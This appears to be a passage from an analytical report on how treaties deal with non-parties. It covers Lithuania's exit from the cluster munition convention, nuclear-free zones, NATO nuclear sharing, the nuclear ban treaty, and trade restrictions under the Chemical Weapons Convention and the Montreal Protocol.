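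By 2024 the stricter wording had prevailed. The annual meeting in Geneva that September condemned any use "by any actor and under any circumstances". Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan all spoke at the meeting and could have objected. The parties also described a duty to discourage the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions as well as their use, which goes beyond the text of Article 21(2). The United States was still sending cluster shells to Ukraine at the time.

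The third review conference was scheduled for 14 to 18 September 2026 in Vientiane, Laos. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists it among the autumn's major meetings. The organisers expected states to adopt a review document, a five-year action plan and a political declaration (Vientiane Times, 2026). A draft of the declaration restated each party's promise never to assist, encourage or induce anyone to engage in a prohibited activity (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). The draft action plan kept the 2024 condemnation.

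The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026) makes its most useful proposals on reporting. The convention's staff would count how many parties raise concerns about alleged use or transfers, and how many report that they have notified non-parties of their obligations. Parties currently have no duty to report on Article 21, a gap that the German answers exposed and that these counts would begin to fill. The plan would not be legally binding, and a government could still keep the content of its talks secret. Because it is a draft, it is evidence only of what the Lao presidency thought states might accept.

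### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania objected to the 2015 condemnation because it wanted to protect cooperation with non-parties. Nine years later it decided it might need cluster munitions of its own. It notified the United Nations of its withdrawal on 6 September 2024, four days before the Geneva meeting opened, and left the convention on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to withdraw from a multilateral treaty banning an entire class of weapon on humanitarian grounds. Lithuania had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, and in 2015 it had been the lead co-sponsor of the first United Nations resolution supporting the convention.

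The Lithuanian government explained the decision in a note, which the Cluster Munition Coalition summarises under seven points. Three of them state the reasons most directly:

- No other state in the region had followed Lithuania into the convention.
- Russia had attacked Ukraine and made wide use of cluster munitions there.
- Lithuania had reassessed its defences and wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools, including cluster munitions".

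Lithuania also called the weapons critical to deterrence, promised advanced munitions with self-destruct features, and said it had kept its obligations in good faith and would continue to respect humanitarian law.

None of the seven points mentions joint operations or Article 21. The article already allowed Lithuania to train and fight alongside Estonia, Latvia, Poland and the United States, all non-parties, but it did not allow Lithuania to own cluster munitions, as its government wanted. Lithuania's withdrawal therefore shows a limit of cooperation clauses, which can ease a party's relations with its allies but do not reduce the military disadvantage of giving up a weapon that an enemy keeps. Within a month of its withdrawal, Lithuania and four other European Union members had also announced plans to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no such clause.

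At least 47 states, including Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan, expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's withdrawal. The coalition's list of these states does not include Germany, France or Spain. The parties meeting in Geneva said they "deeply regretted" the decision, urged Lithuania to reconsider and offered talks. They acknowledged that Lithuania had exercised its national sovereignty, and the convention gave them no means of stopping the withdrawal. Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing membership back to 112.

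### New purchases and sales

Recent American policy has moved further from the convention. In July 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 42 to 15 against an amendment that would have barred funding for exports of cluster munitions. That September, Israel signed a three-year contract to produce cluster munitions and transfer them to the United States, according to Handicap International. In December the United States cast its first vote against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the convention, after abstaining the year before. Only Russia also voted no, while 138 states voted in favour.

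These decisions involved non-parties, and there is no evidence that Article 21 influenced them. They are still relevant to the duty to discourage use, because fifteen years of cooperation under the convention have not persuaded the United States, the most important non-party ally, to give up the weapon. American stocks may now start to grow again. Allied pressure may have delayed this. American companies stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, and the Cluster Munition Coalition attributes decisions of this kind partly to questions from financial institutions.

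A planned sale in 2026 involved parties more directly. In August the State Department notified Congress of a proposal to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria would handle the transfer. Bulgaria is a party to the convention. Türkiye is not, but it told the convention's president in 2021 that it did not intend to transfer cluster munitions. Press reports also described a Greek plan to supply Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, though researchers could not confirm any delivery.

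The coalition lists both Bulgaria and the Czech Republic among the states that consider transit banned and do not accept Article 21 as an excuse for assistance, so either would contradict its own stated interpretation if it allowed such a deal. Neither government is on record as citing Article 21 in its defence. The article would be a weak defence, because a commercial sale is hard to describe as "military cooperation and operations". The Bulgarian case is the more serious test of compliance, since the American notice names Bulgarian companies and describes a plan that the authorities could still stop.

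Iran repeatedly fired cluster munitions at Israel during the 2026 war, and three of the attacks killed at least eight people and injured dozens, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Israel, the United States or both were also alleged to have used them in Iran, but Nicolo Scarpat, a policy researcher, told the newspaper that the Monitor could not independently verify these claims.

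No documented act links any party to the alleged strikes in Iran, and no government has publicly invoked Article 21 over them. If researchers confirm that the United States used cluster munitions there, its allies will have to explain whether their bases, fuel or intelligence contributed, and show what they did beforehand to discourage the use.

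## What happens when nuclear treaties leave cooperation with nuclear-armed allies unsettled?

No nuclear treaty has a clause on cooperation with non-parties like Article 21 of the cluster munition convention, although many of the same allies face the same problem on a larger scale. They rely on a nuclear umbrella, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) counts 33 umbrella states: 29 NATO members, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Belarus. Belarus relies on Russia, and the other 32 rely on the United States.

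Treaties creating nuclear-free zones let each party decide whether to admit an ally's ships and bombers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention an ally's bombs on a party's soil, so NATO relies on an American interpretation from 1967. The 2017 prohibition treaty bans its parties from hosting nuclear weapons or assisting in activities it prohibits, but leaves them to work out what else they may do in an alliance.

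### Visits and transit in nuclear-free zones

Article 5 of the 1985 Treaty of Rarotonga, which covers the South Pacific, requires each party to prevent the stationing of nuclear explosive devices in its territory. Stationing includes storing them, deploying them, and carrying them over land or inland waters. But each party "in the exercise of its sovereign rights remains free to decide for itself" whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields. Each party may also decide whether foreign aircraft may cross its airspace, and whether foreign ships may navigate its territorial sea in ways that go beyond their passage rights under the law of the sea.

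Australia led the negotiations and wanted American warships to keep visiting. Vanuatu thought the result too weak and at first refused to sign.

The treaty's ban on assistance is also narrow. Article 3 bars parties from helping any state make or acquire a nuclear device, but it does not bar them from helping a state that already has nuclear weapons to keep, move or use them. Australia can therefore host the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, which helps the United States detect missile launches, without breaching that article.

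Two later treaties copied the rule on visits with small changes.

| Treaty | What counts as stationing | Who decides on visits and transit |
|---|---|---|
| Rarotonga (South Pacific), 1985 | Storage, installation, deployment, and transport on land or inland waters | Each party |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia), 1995 | Storage, installation and deployment, with no mention of transport | Each party, "on being notified" |
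| Pelindaba (Africa), 1996 | Much the same as Rarotonga | Each party, "without prejudice to the purposes and objectives" of the treaty |

The additions probably make little practical difference. The Bangkok treaty presupposes that the party will be notified of a visit, but does not require the notice to mention nuclear weapons, and the United States generally refuses to confirm or deny that a particular ship or aircraft is carrying them. The Pelindaba wording might support a complaint that regular nuclear visits defeat the purpose of an African zone, but it does not limit their number or length. The Pelindaba treaty's map also includes Diego Garcia, with a note that leaves sovereignty open, and Britain has not accepted that the zone applies to the American base there.

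### New Zealand turns away a destroyer

New Zealand elected a Labour government in July 1984 on a promise to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. David Lange, the new prime minister, wanted to stay in ANZUS, the 1951 defence pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Early in 1985, the United States asked to send the USS Buchanan, a conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges. The United States would not say whether the ship was carrying any, New Zealand could not establish that it wasn't, and Lange's government refused the visit.

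The United States cancelled joint exercises with New Zealand and shared less intelligence with it. In August 1986 it suspended its ANZUS security obligations to New Zealand. American officials worried less about access to New Zealand's harbours than about other allies following its example.

The New Zealand parliament wrote the policy into law in 1987. The prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The prime minister can rely on New Zealand's own assessment, so an ally doesn't have to say whether its ship carries nuclear weapons. The Act also bars nuclear-powered ships. Its ban on assistance is wider than the one in the Treaty of Rarotonga. New Zealand's officials and soldiers commit a crime, anywhere in the world, if they help someone else to possess a nuclear device, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

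Military cooperation recovered slowly. The United States took tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships in the early 1990s, which removed most of the practical difficulty, and New Zealand troops later served alongside Americans in Afghanistan. But no American warship visited until November 2016, when the USS Sampson came for a naval anniversary and then helped after an earthquake. Thirty years after the break, the United States had still not formally restored its security guarantee to New Zealand.

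### Australia admits the bombers

Australia and New Zealand both signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in August 1985, during this dispute, but they applied the same rule in opposite ways.

American B-52 bombers had been passing through Darwin since a 1981 agreement. Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced then that they would carry no bombs, and that no aircraft with nuclear weapons would cross or use Australia without the government's prior knowledge and agreement. More recently, the United States has paid for works to make room for six B-52s at the Tindal air base in northern Australia. Officials told the Australian Senate in February 2023 that the treaty banned stationing nuclear weapons but did not prevent visits by foreign aircraft. The government also said it respected the American policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. It had moved from announcing that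 visiting bombers were unarmed to accepting that it might not be told, and both positions are compatible with Article 5.

The treaty sets no time limit on visits, so it is unclear when a visit becomes stationing. It does not restrict bombers themselves, so B-52s without nuclear weapons could stay at Tindal permanently. If aircraft carrying nuclear bombs rotated through the base so that some were always there, Australia could argue that each was visiting, but other parties would have good reason to call that stationing.

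The case shows that a good compliance record means little under a rule of this kind. Neither country broke the treaty, because Article 5 let each decide whether to allow visits. New Zealand had refused the Buchanan months before the treaty opened for signature, using the right of any state to turn away a foreign warship. Article 5 confirmed that right but did not protect states from the consequences of using it.

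### How NATO fitted its bombs into the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye together host about 100 to 120 American B61 bombs, according to Norwegian People's Aid. The bombs are stored in underground vaults at six air bases and remain in American custody. In a war, the United States could release them to European pilots, who would deliver them in their own countries' aircraft. NATO calls this nuclear sharing.

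The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not clearly permit an American officer to hand a German pilot a live nuclear bomb to drop. In Article I, nuclear-armed parties promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". In Article II, the other parties promise not to receive them. Handing over the bomb would seem to be exactly such a transfer.

The United States gave its answer in 1967, in a set of written replies to questions from its allies about the draft treaty. The reasoning has four steps:

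1. The treaty covers bombs and warheads. It does not cover the aircraft and missiles that carry them, so allies may own those.
2. An American bomb stored in an allied country has not been transferred while the United States keeps control of it.
3. The treaty does not deal with consultation and planning among allies, so they may plan nuclear operations together.
4. A transfer would take place only after a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling".

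American negotiators showed these replies to the Soviet Union, which did not object. In return, the United States had given up a plan for a nuclear fleet owned jointly by NATO members. The United States published the replies in July 1968, when it sent the treaty to the Senate.

NATO still relies heavily on this history to defend nuclear sharing. In NATO's *North Atlantic Council statement on the occasion of the 11th review conference* (2026), the allies maintain that sharing has "always been fully consistent" with the treaty and that the arrangements were in place before it entered into force in 1970 and when its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. Boris Ruge, a NATO assistant secretary general, told the conference that the arrangements were also known when states negotiated the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence as arms control hopes face 'grave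 challenges'* (2026). NATO adds that sharing has prevented proliferation, presumably because allies with access to American bombs had less reason to build their own.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long disputed the legality of nuclear sharing, and China also objects to it. Russia objected too, until it announced in 2023 that it would place nuclear weapons in Belarus. Russian officials now insist that any warheads there remain under Russian control, the same argument NATO makes for its sharing arrangements. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) told a preparatory meeting for the review conference that a "small but growing number" of parties were undermining the treaty in this way.

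NATO has a good case that nuclear sharing is legal in peacetime. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of nuclear weapons, and a bomb that stays in an American vault under American guard has not been transferred. Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the prohibition treaty and opposes sharing, accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not formally prohibit stationing as long as the nuclear-armed state keeps control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance also gives critics little support, because it covers only the spread of weapons to new owners.

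The fourth step is much weaker. The treaty has no provision suspending it in wartime, and a promise not to receive nuclear weapons would be worth little if it lapsed when a country most wanted them. The argument is possible only because the treaty lacks the words "under any circumstances", which the cluster munition convention and the prohibition treaty both contain.

Ruge's argument about what other governments knew is only partly convincing. They almost certainly knew that there were American nuclear weapons in Europe, though the United States kept its legal interpretation out of public debate until the treaty was open for signature, and the Soviet Union's silence did not bind other states. States that joined later could have read the published replies, which somewhat supports NATO's position. But the continuing objections make it hard to claim that all the parties have since accepted that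 interpretation.

### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document for the third conference in a row. An early draft included language on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence (the nuclear umbrella) and expressed concern about possible new arrangements. None of this remained by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

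The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the conference's failure mainly to a sentence about Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. The dispute over nuclear sharing did not cause the failure. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the fourth revision. It is not clear who had the passage on sharing removed, but without it the text was easier for NATO members to support.

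The concern about new arrangements had a factual basis. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs. In March of that year, Poland's president called for American nuclear weapons on Polish soil, and Lithuania's defence minister said the country could reconsider its constitutional ban on weapons of mass destruction if allies made realistic proposals. Lithuania had left the cluster munition convention days earlier.

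Campaigners and allied governments still disagreed strongly in New York. In ICAN's *NGO Statement* (2026), European groups complained of "deviations in the interpretation and implementation" of the treaty. Germany told the conference that the German government had to focus on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union, and that NATO had never obstructed nuclear disarmament. According to IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear weapons, ICAN's German branch replied that the government was managing the status quo instead of changing it.

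### What the prohibition treaty says about allies

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons rules out nuclear sharing arrangements. Under Article 1(1)(e), each party promises never under any circumstances to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. This restores the phrase "in any way", which the cluster munition negotiators had dropped. Article 1(1)(g) separately forbids a party to "allow any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons in its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The cluster munition convention has no express rule on hosting weapons.

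The treaty makes a temporary exception for host countries. Article 4(4), which begins "Notwithstanding Article 1 (b) and (g)", lets a state join while another country's nuclear weapons are still on its soil, provided it has them removed promptly (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In 2022, the parties set the deadline for removal at 90 days.

Article 18 of the prohibition treaty leaves a party's obligations under existing agreements unaffected "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". It therefore protects alliance commitments only where they already comply with the treaty. A NATO member that joined would still have to help defend its allies, but could not cite a NATO commitment to justify storing American nuclear bombs.

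The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons does not mention transit or military cooperation in general. During the 2017 negotiations, several states sought an explicit ban on transit but did not get one. Norwegian People's Aid suggests that nuclear weapons which enter a party's territory and do not leave swiftly may count as deployed. It estimates the limit at about 72 hours normally, and less when tensions are high, but the treaty's text gives no basis for this figure.

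### Could an ally join and stay in the alliance?

Norwegian People's Aid argues that NATO members could join the prohibition treaty without leaving NATO. The argument runs as follows:

1. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created the alliance, does not mention nuclear weapons. Members support nuclear deterrence through later documents, above all NATO's Strategic Concept of 2022.
2. Members don't have to endorse every line of those documents. Some have used footnotes in the past to distance themselves from particular statements.
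3. The prohibition treaty forbids helping with nuclear weapons or encouraging others to have them. It does not forbid membership of an alliance, or joint planning, exercises and operations that involve only conventional forces.
4. An ally could therefore comply by renouncing the umbrella. It might declare that it "does not support the possession or use of nuclear weapons" on its behalf, and end any nuclear work of its own.

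The amount of work that would take varies widely. Norwegian People's Aid identifies seven kinds of conduct by the 33 umbrella states in 2025 that it considers incompatible with the assistance ban.

| Conduct in 2025 | Umbrella states involved | What an ally would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing policies that support nuclear weapons | 33 | Reject the nuclear passages in alliance documents |
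| Taking part in nuclear planning | 33 | Withdraw from it |
| Providing forces for nuclear missions | 15 | End their nuclear role |
| Joining nuclear strike exercises or displays | 13 | Stay away |
| Giving logistical or technical support | 6 | Stop the support and have any weapons removed |
| Letting companies make or maintain key components | 5 | Stop the companies |
| Owning or financing firms in the industry | 4 | Give up significant holdings |

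Canada, Iceland and Portugal appear only in the first two rows, so they could comply mostly by changing what they say and which meetings they attend. A NATO member can stay out of the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, as France already does, although France has nuclear weapons of its own. Norway appears in four rows. Germany and Italy appear in all seven, and would have to give up American bombs, end their pilots' nuclear role and change the work of arms companies.

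This reading leaves parties considerable room to cooperate because it defines assistance narrowly. The help must contribute significantly to a banned activity that is under way or imminent, and the helper must know that it would do so in the ordinary course of events. A military analyst who sends an ally routine weather reports would probably not be assisting under this test, even if a bomber crew later read them. Human Rights Watch's test for cluster munitions is broader.

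Norwegian People's Aid does not normally presume that a bomber able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons is on a nuclear mission, so in its view a party to the treaty may usually host, refuel or escort one. In March 2025, Norwegian fighters escorted an American B-52 over Oslo. The organisation could not establish whether this and other joint flights that year were displays of nuclear or conventional strength, and did not classify any of them as a clear conflict with the treaty. By the same reasoning, Australia could join and probably go on receiving B-52s at Tindal, as long as nothing showed that their purpose was nuclear. This approach allows some of the cooperation that a cooperation clause would, but it comes from a research project and does not protect governments in a legal dispute.

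### The reply from NATO governments

NATO's reply is mainly political. In their 2026 statement, the allies repeat that NATO "will remain a nuclear alliance" as long as nuclear weapons exist, reject attempts to "delegitimise nuclear deterrence", and say that the prohibition treaty does not change their countries' legal obligations. The last point is correct, because a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it, but it does not address whether a NATO member could choose to join.

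When Germany attended the first meeting of parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as an observer in 2022, it said that joining would conflict with its membership of NATO, including nuclear deterrence. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations, cast the only vote against the treaty and also cited its NATO commitments.

These governments have not shown that the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to support nuclear weapons, and Norwegian People's Aid seems right that it does not. Their better argument is about the effect on the alliance. NATO members try to convince adversaries that an attack on any of them could bring a nuclear response. A member that publicly rejects this makes the threat less credible, while others still bear the risks of hosting the bombs. That member may also still benefit from the threat, because an adversary could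 not be sure that the United States would respect the member's wishes. If the member is a host country such as Germany, another ally might also have to take over its bombs and aircraft.

The United States pressed this view on its allies, as it had with cluster munitions. In October 2016, before the United Nations voted to start negotiations, it warned its NATO allies in a paper that a ban could disrupt nuclear planning, training and transit. It urged them to vote no rather than abstain. In 2017 the American defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned Sweden, then outside NATO, that signing could damage defence cooperation. Sweden did not sign. A group of American allies had pressed together for a cooperation clause in Dublin, but the Netherlands was the only NATO member at the 2017 talks.

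### Which allies have joined, and do parties comply?

None of the 33 umbrella states has joined the prohibition treaty, but some other American allies have. The Philippines, which has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951, became a party in 2021. It lets American forces use several of its bases under a 2014 agreement that rules out storing nuclear weapons there. Thailand, another long-standing ally, was among the first states to ratify. New Zealand, which had already lost its American guarantee, ratified in 2018.

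The Philippines and Thailand show that a military alliance with the United States is compatible with the treaty in practice. The United States did not suspend its alliance with either country, although it had done so with New Zealand. The two countries are weaker evidence about NATO, because they had no seat in a nuclear planning group and no nuclear role to give up. They also don't settle whether the lack of a cooperation clause keeps the umbrella states out, since most of those states would also have to change a defence policy they want to keep.

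Norwegian People's Aid found that no party breached the ban on assistance in 2025, while 38 non-parties acted in ways that it would forbid. The organisation warns that its information is probably incomplete because of military secrecy. Most parties also have no nuclear-armed ally to help, which explains much of their compliance.

The one recent breach of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons that Norwegian People's Aid has identified involved Kazakhstan, which is allied to Russia and leases it the Sary-Shagan test site. In April 2024, Russia fired an intercontinental missile towards the site, and Norwegian People's Aid concluded that Kazakhstan had assisted with nuclear weapons by allowing this. Kazakhstan presided over the meeting of the treaty's parties in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid found no such test at the site in 2025 and judged Kazakhstan compliant again.

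The Marshall Islands, a non-party that depends on the United States for its defence, is in a similar position. American test missiles landed at Kwajalein Atoll three times in 2025. Norwegian People's Aid interprets the treaty as allowing the Marshall Islands to join and keep the test site, but the missile tests would have to stop. A cooperation clause modelled on Article 21 might have let both countries argue that a test under a military agreement with an ally was permitted cooperation. Without such a clause, Kazakhstan cannot make that argument, and the simplest remedy would be for Russia to fire its missiles elsewhere, which it could do at another test base it has been building in Siberia.

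### What the parties adopted in December 2026

The prohibition treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The treaty had 75 parties by then, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Parke (2026) counted 101 states, including those that had only signed, in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*.

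According to the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the declaration challenges "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", the thinking behind nuclear umbrellas, and calls on all non-parties to join. It also promises dialogue with them. In March 2025, the parties had similarly described deterrence as "posited on the very existence of nuclear risk", as quoted in Acheson's *Disarming Deterrence to Save the World* (2025).

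The new declaration expresses alarm at growing reliance on nuclear weapons in security policy and at moves to deploy new types. In the Japanese campaigner's newsletter *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, Kawasaki (2026) connects this with Japan, where some politicians want to relax the policy of not allowing nuclear weapons into the country. They expect that the United States may deploy a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia.

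The conference's decisions on "assistance" concern help for people harmed by nuclear weapons, not the assistance the treaty bans. The parties set up a voluntary mechanism for such help and agreed on a work plan for attracting new members. Perera (2026) reports in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that they also made their scientific advisory group permanent and created a committee on a trust fund for victims. Published accounts of the conference mention no decision that defines banned assistance, sets a time limit for transit, or lists what an umbrella state would have to give up.

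The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, credited the treaty with reinforcing the norm against nuclear sharing but told the parties that the treaty had not put enough pressure on nuclear-armed states to disarm.

Australia sent the deputy speaker of its lower house to the conference as an observer, according to Kawasaki. If Australia or a NATO member wanted to join the nuclear ban treaty, it would have to settle the terms largely by itself. It could attach a declaration explaining which joint operations it meant to continue, as Australia did with the Mine Ban Treaty, but Article 16 of the nuclear ban treaty forbids reservations, and other parties could dispute its interpretation. A NATO member would also have to explain how it could belong both to an alliance that in 2024 called nuclear deterrence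 the "cornerstone" of its security and to a treaty whose parties call deterrence a fallacy.

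## What happens when a treaty restricts dealings with outsiders instead?

Unlike cooperation clauses, which make joining easier, some treaties put pressure on states to join by requiring parties to limit trade with non-parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this for toxic chemicals and the Montreal Protocol for substances that deplete the ozone layer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does it less directly for nuclear material. These rules also keep dangerous goods away from states that have accepted no limits on them. The evidence that they lead states to join is strongest for the Montreal Protocol, though even there their effect is hard to separate from that of other incentives.

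### Chemicals on three lists

Many chemicals that can be used to make weapons also have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them into three lists, called schedules, and sets looser trade rules for those that industry uses in bulk. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention* on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty.

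| Schedule | Examples | Transfers to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned since the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997 |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardants) | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

Even between parties, Schedule 1 chemicals may be transferred only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not transfer them to a third state, which stops a non-party from obtaining them through a friendly party.

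The Schedule 2 ban covers purchases as well as sales. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, delayed the ban for three years, which gave governments time to join before they lost their suppliers. In the meantime, a non-party's government had to certify which chemicals it was buying, who would use them and for what, and promise not to resell them. The OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000) then exempted packaged consumer goods and products containing no more than 1% or 10% of the chemical, depending on which part of the schedule lists it.

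Schedule 3 chemicals still need only the certificate. The treaty required parties to consider stricter measures five years after it entered into force. The OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) referred the question to the organisation's executive council, but exempted products containing up to 30% of a Schedule 3 chemical. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* reported continuing talks about a full ban. The parties never adopted one, and it would have disrupted much more ordinary trade than the Schedule 2 ban did.

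### Did the chemical bans bring states in?

The United States is the best-documented case. In April 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to enter into force without Senate approval. The Commerce Department warned senators that allies which had ratified it "will be required to impose controls on us" if the United States stayed out. Even the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, accepted that American chemical exporters would then face stricter limits.

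The ban put only a small share of the industry's exports at risk. The hearing record in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention* shows that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first estimated that share at $600 million a year. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, pointed out that the association had since given $227 million as the upper limit for lost sales. The association's president, Frederick Webber, replied that the ban would affect $500 million to $600 million of trade in both directions. The industry exported more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, so even the original figure was about 1% of its exports.

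Helms also said that a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the association's figure, and that most of it went to countries that had not ratified. Webber could not confirm this at the hearing. If Helms was right, staying out of the treaty would not have cost the industry those sales, but joining might have, because amiton is on Schedule 2 and American companies would have had to stop selling it to non-parties in 2000.

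The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it entered into force. The trade rules gave its supporters a concrete argument and a deadline. But Webber's main argument was that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, so the rules were probably not decisive.

Almost every state is now a party to the convention. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) counted 193 parties in August 2025. Israel had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had done neither. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting membership but give no example of a state that joined because of them.

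Several of the states most reluctant to join the Chemical Weapons Convention acted for reasons other than its trade restrictions. Iraq, Libya and Syria were all non-parties in 2003. Libya joined when it gave up its weapons programmes, Iraq after the American-led invasion, and Syria in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Egypt has linked its refusal to join to Israel's suspected nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so easier access to restricted chemicals, such as those used in flame retardants, is unlikely to change its position.

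### How the Montreal Protocol treats outsiders

The Montreal Protocol controls substances that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The current text of *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, bans imports of the main CFCs from non-parties as of 1 January 1990 and exports to them as of 1 January 1993. Parties added similar bans as they brought more substances under control. The bans on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses, began in 2004.

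The original 1987 version was softer on exports. It barred only developing-country parties from selling to non-parties after 1993. Other parties could go on selling, but the exports would count against their own limits. The treaty text in East Germany's official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), defines a party's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

and provides that from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. Suppose a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs, imported none and sold 20 tonnes to a non-party. Its consumption would be 80 tonnes under the old count and 100 under the new one, so it would have to make less or sell less at home to stay within its limit. The parties later replaced this rule with an outright export ban for everyone.

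Article 4 also provides for bans on importing products, such as refrigerators, that contain the substances. Parties must discourage exports of technology for making or using the substances, and may not offer new subsidies or loans for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Technology for recycling or replacing the substances is exempt from both rules.

Paragraph 8 makes an exception that lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that the state is "in full compliance" with the protocol's controls and has submitted data to show it. The non-party must also follow Article 4, so it has to refuse trade with other outsiders. Both this exception and Article 21(3) of the cluster munition convention open with "Notwithstanding", but Article 21(3) requires nothing of the non-party ally.

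A list published with UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* includes a decision applying the exception to Colombia, and a committee of ten parties assessed the data that non-parties submitted. Some governments therefore adopted the treaty's substantive rules, or tried to show that they had, before joining it.

Paragraph 9 applies the same pressure to existing parties. A state that has joined the protocol but not accepted the controls on a newer substance counts as a non-party for that substance. A government that does not accept an amendment can therefore lose access to trade in whatever the amendment covers.

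### Barrett's argument

By 2009, 196 governments had ratified the protocol. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that its trade restrictions made cooperation self-enforcing, meaning that each country did better by taking part even though nobody could compel it to. Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, sets out the underlying problem, and the full argument has four steps:

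1. Every country benefits when others protect the ozone layer, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it.
2. No authority can force a country to join a treaty or stop it from leaving, so the treaty itself has to make membership the better choice.
3. A trade ban can do this, because an outsider loses its trade with every party, and that loss grows as more countries join.
4. The threat works only if parties would really carry it out. For ozone they had a reason to, because production could otherwise move to non-parties and undo the parties' cuts.

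A simple example with invented numbers shows why early membership matters. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, trade in the controlled goods is worth 1 to a country for each partner it has, and complying with the treaty costs 30. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses *k*. A country that joins pays 30 and also loses its trade with the 99 − *k* countries still outside. Joining is better when

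*k* > 30 + (99 − *k*)

which means when at least 65 others have joined. Below that number, the trade ban discourages membership, because most of a country's partners are outsiders. Above it, each new member makes staying out more costly for the rest.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by not entering into force until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to give up its trade with outsiders until countries making up most of the market had joined.

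Near-universal membership and the non-parties' efforts to qualify for the exception both fit Barrett's account. But countries had other incentives besides the trade bans. The protocol let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help pay for those cuts. Chemical companies also found substitutes, which made the controls cheaper. Since all this happened within a few years, we cannot tell from membership totals how much the trade bans added. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly as many parties, although its trade penalty was tiny for a country like the United States.

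The bans probably mattered most to countries that depended on imported CFCs or hoped to export refrigerators. They also gave companies less reason to move production to a non-party, whether or not the bans persuaded any country to join.

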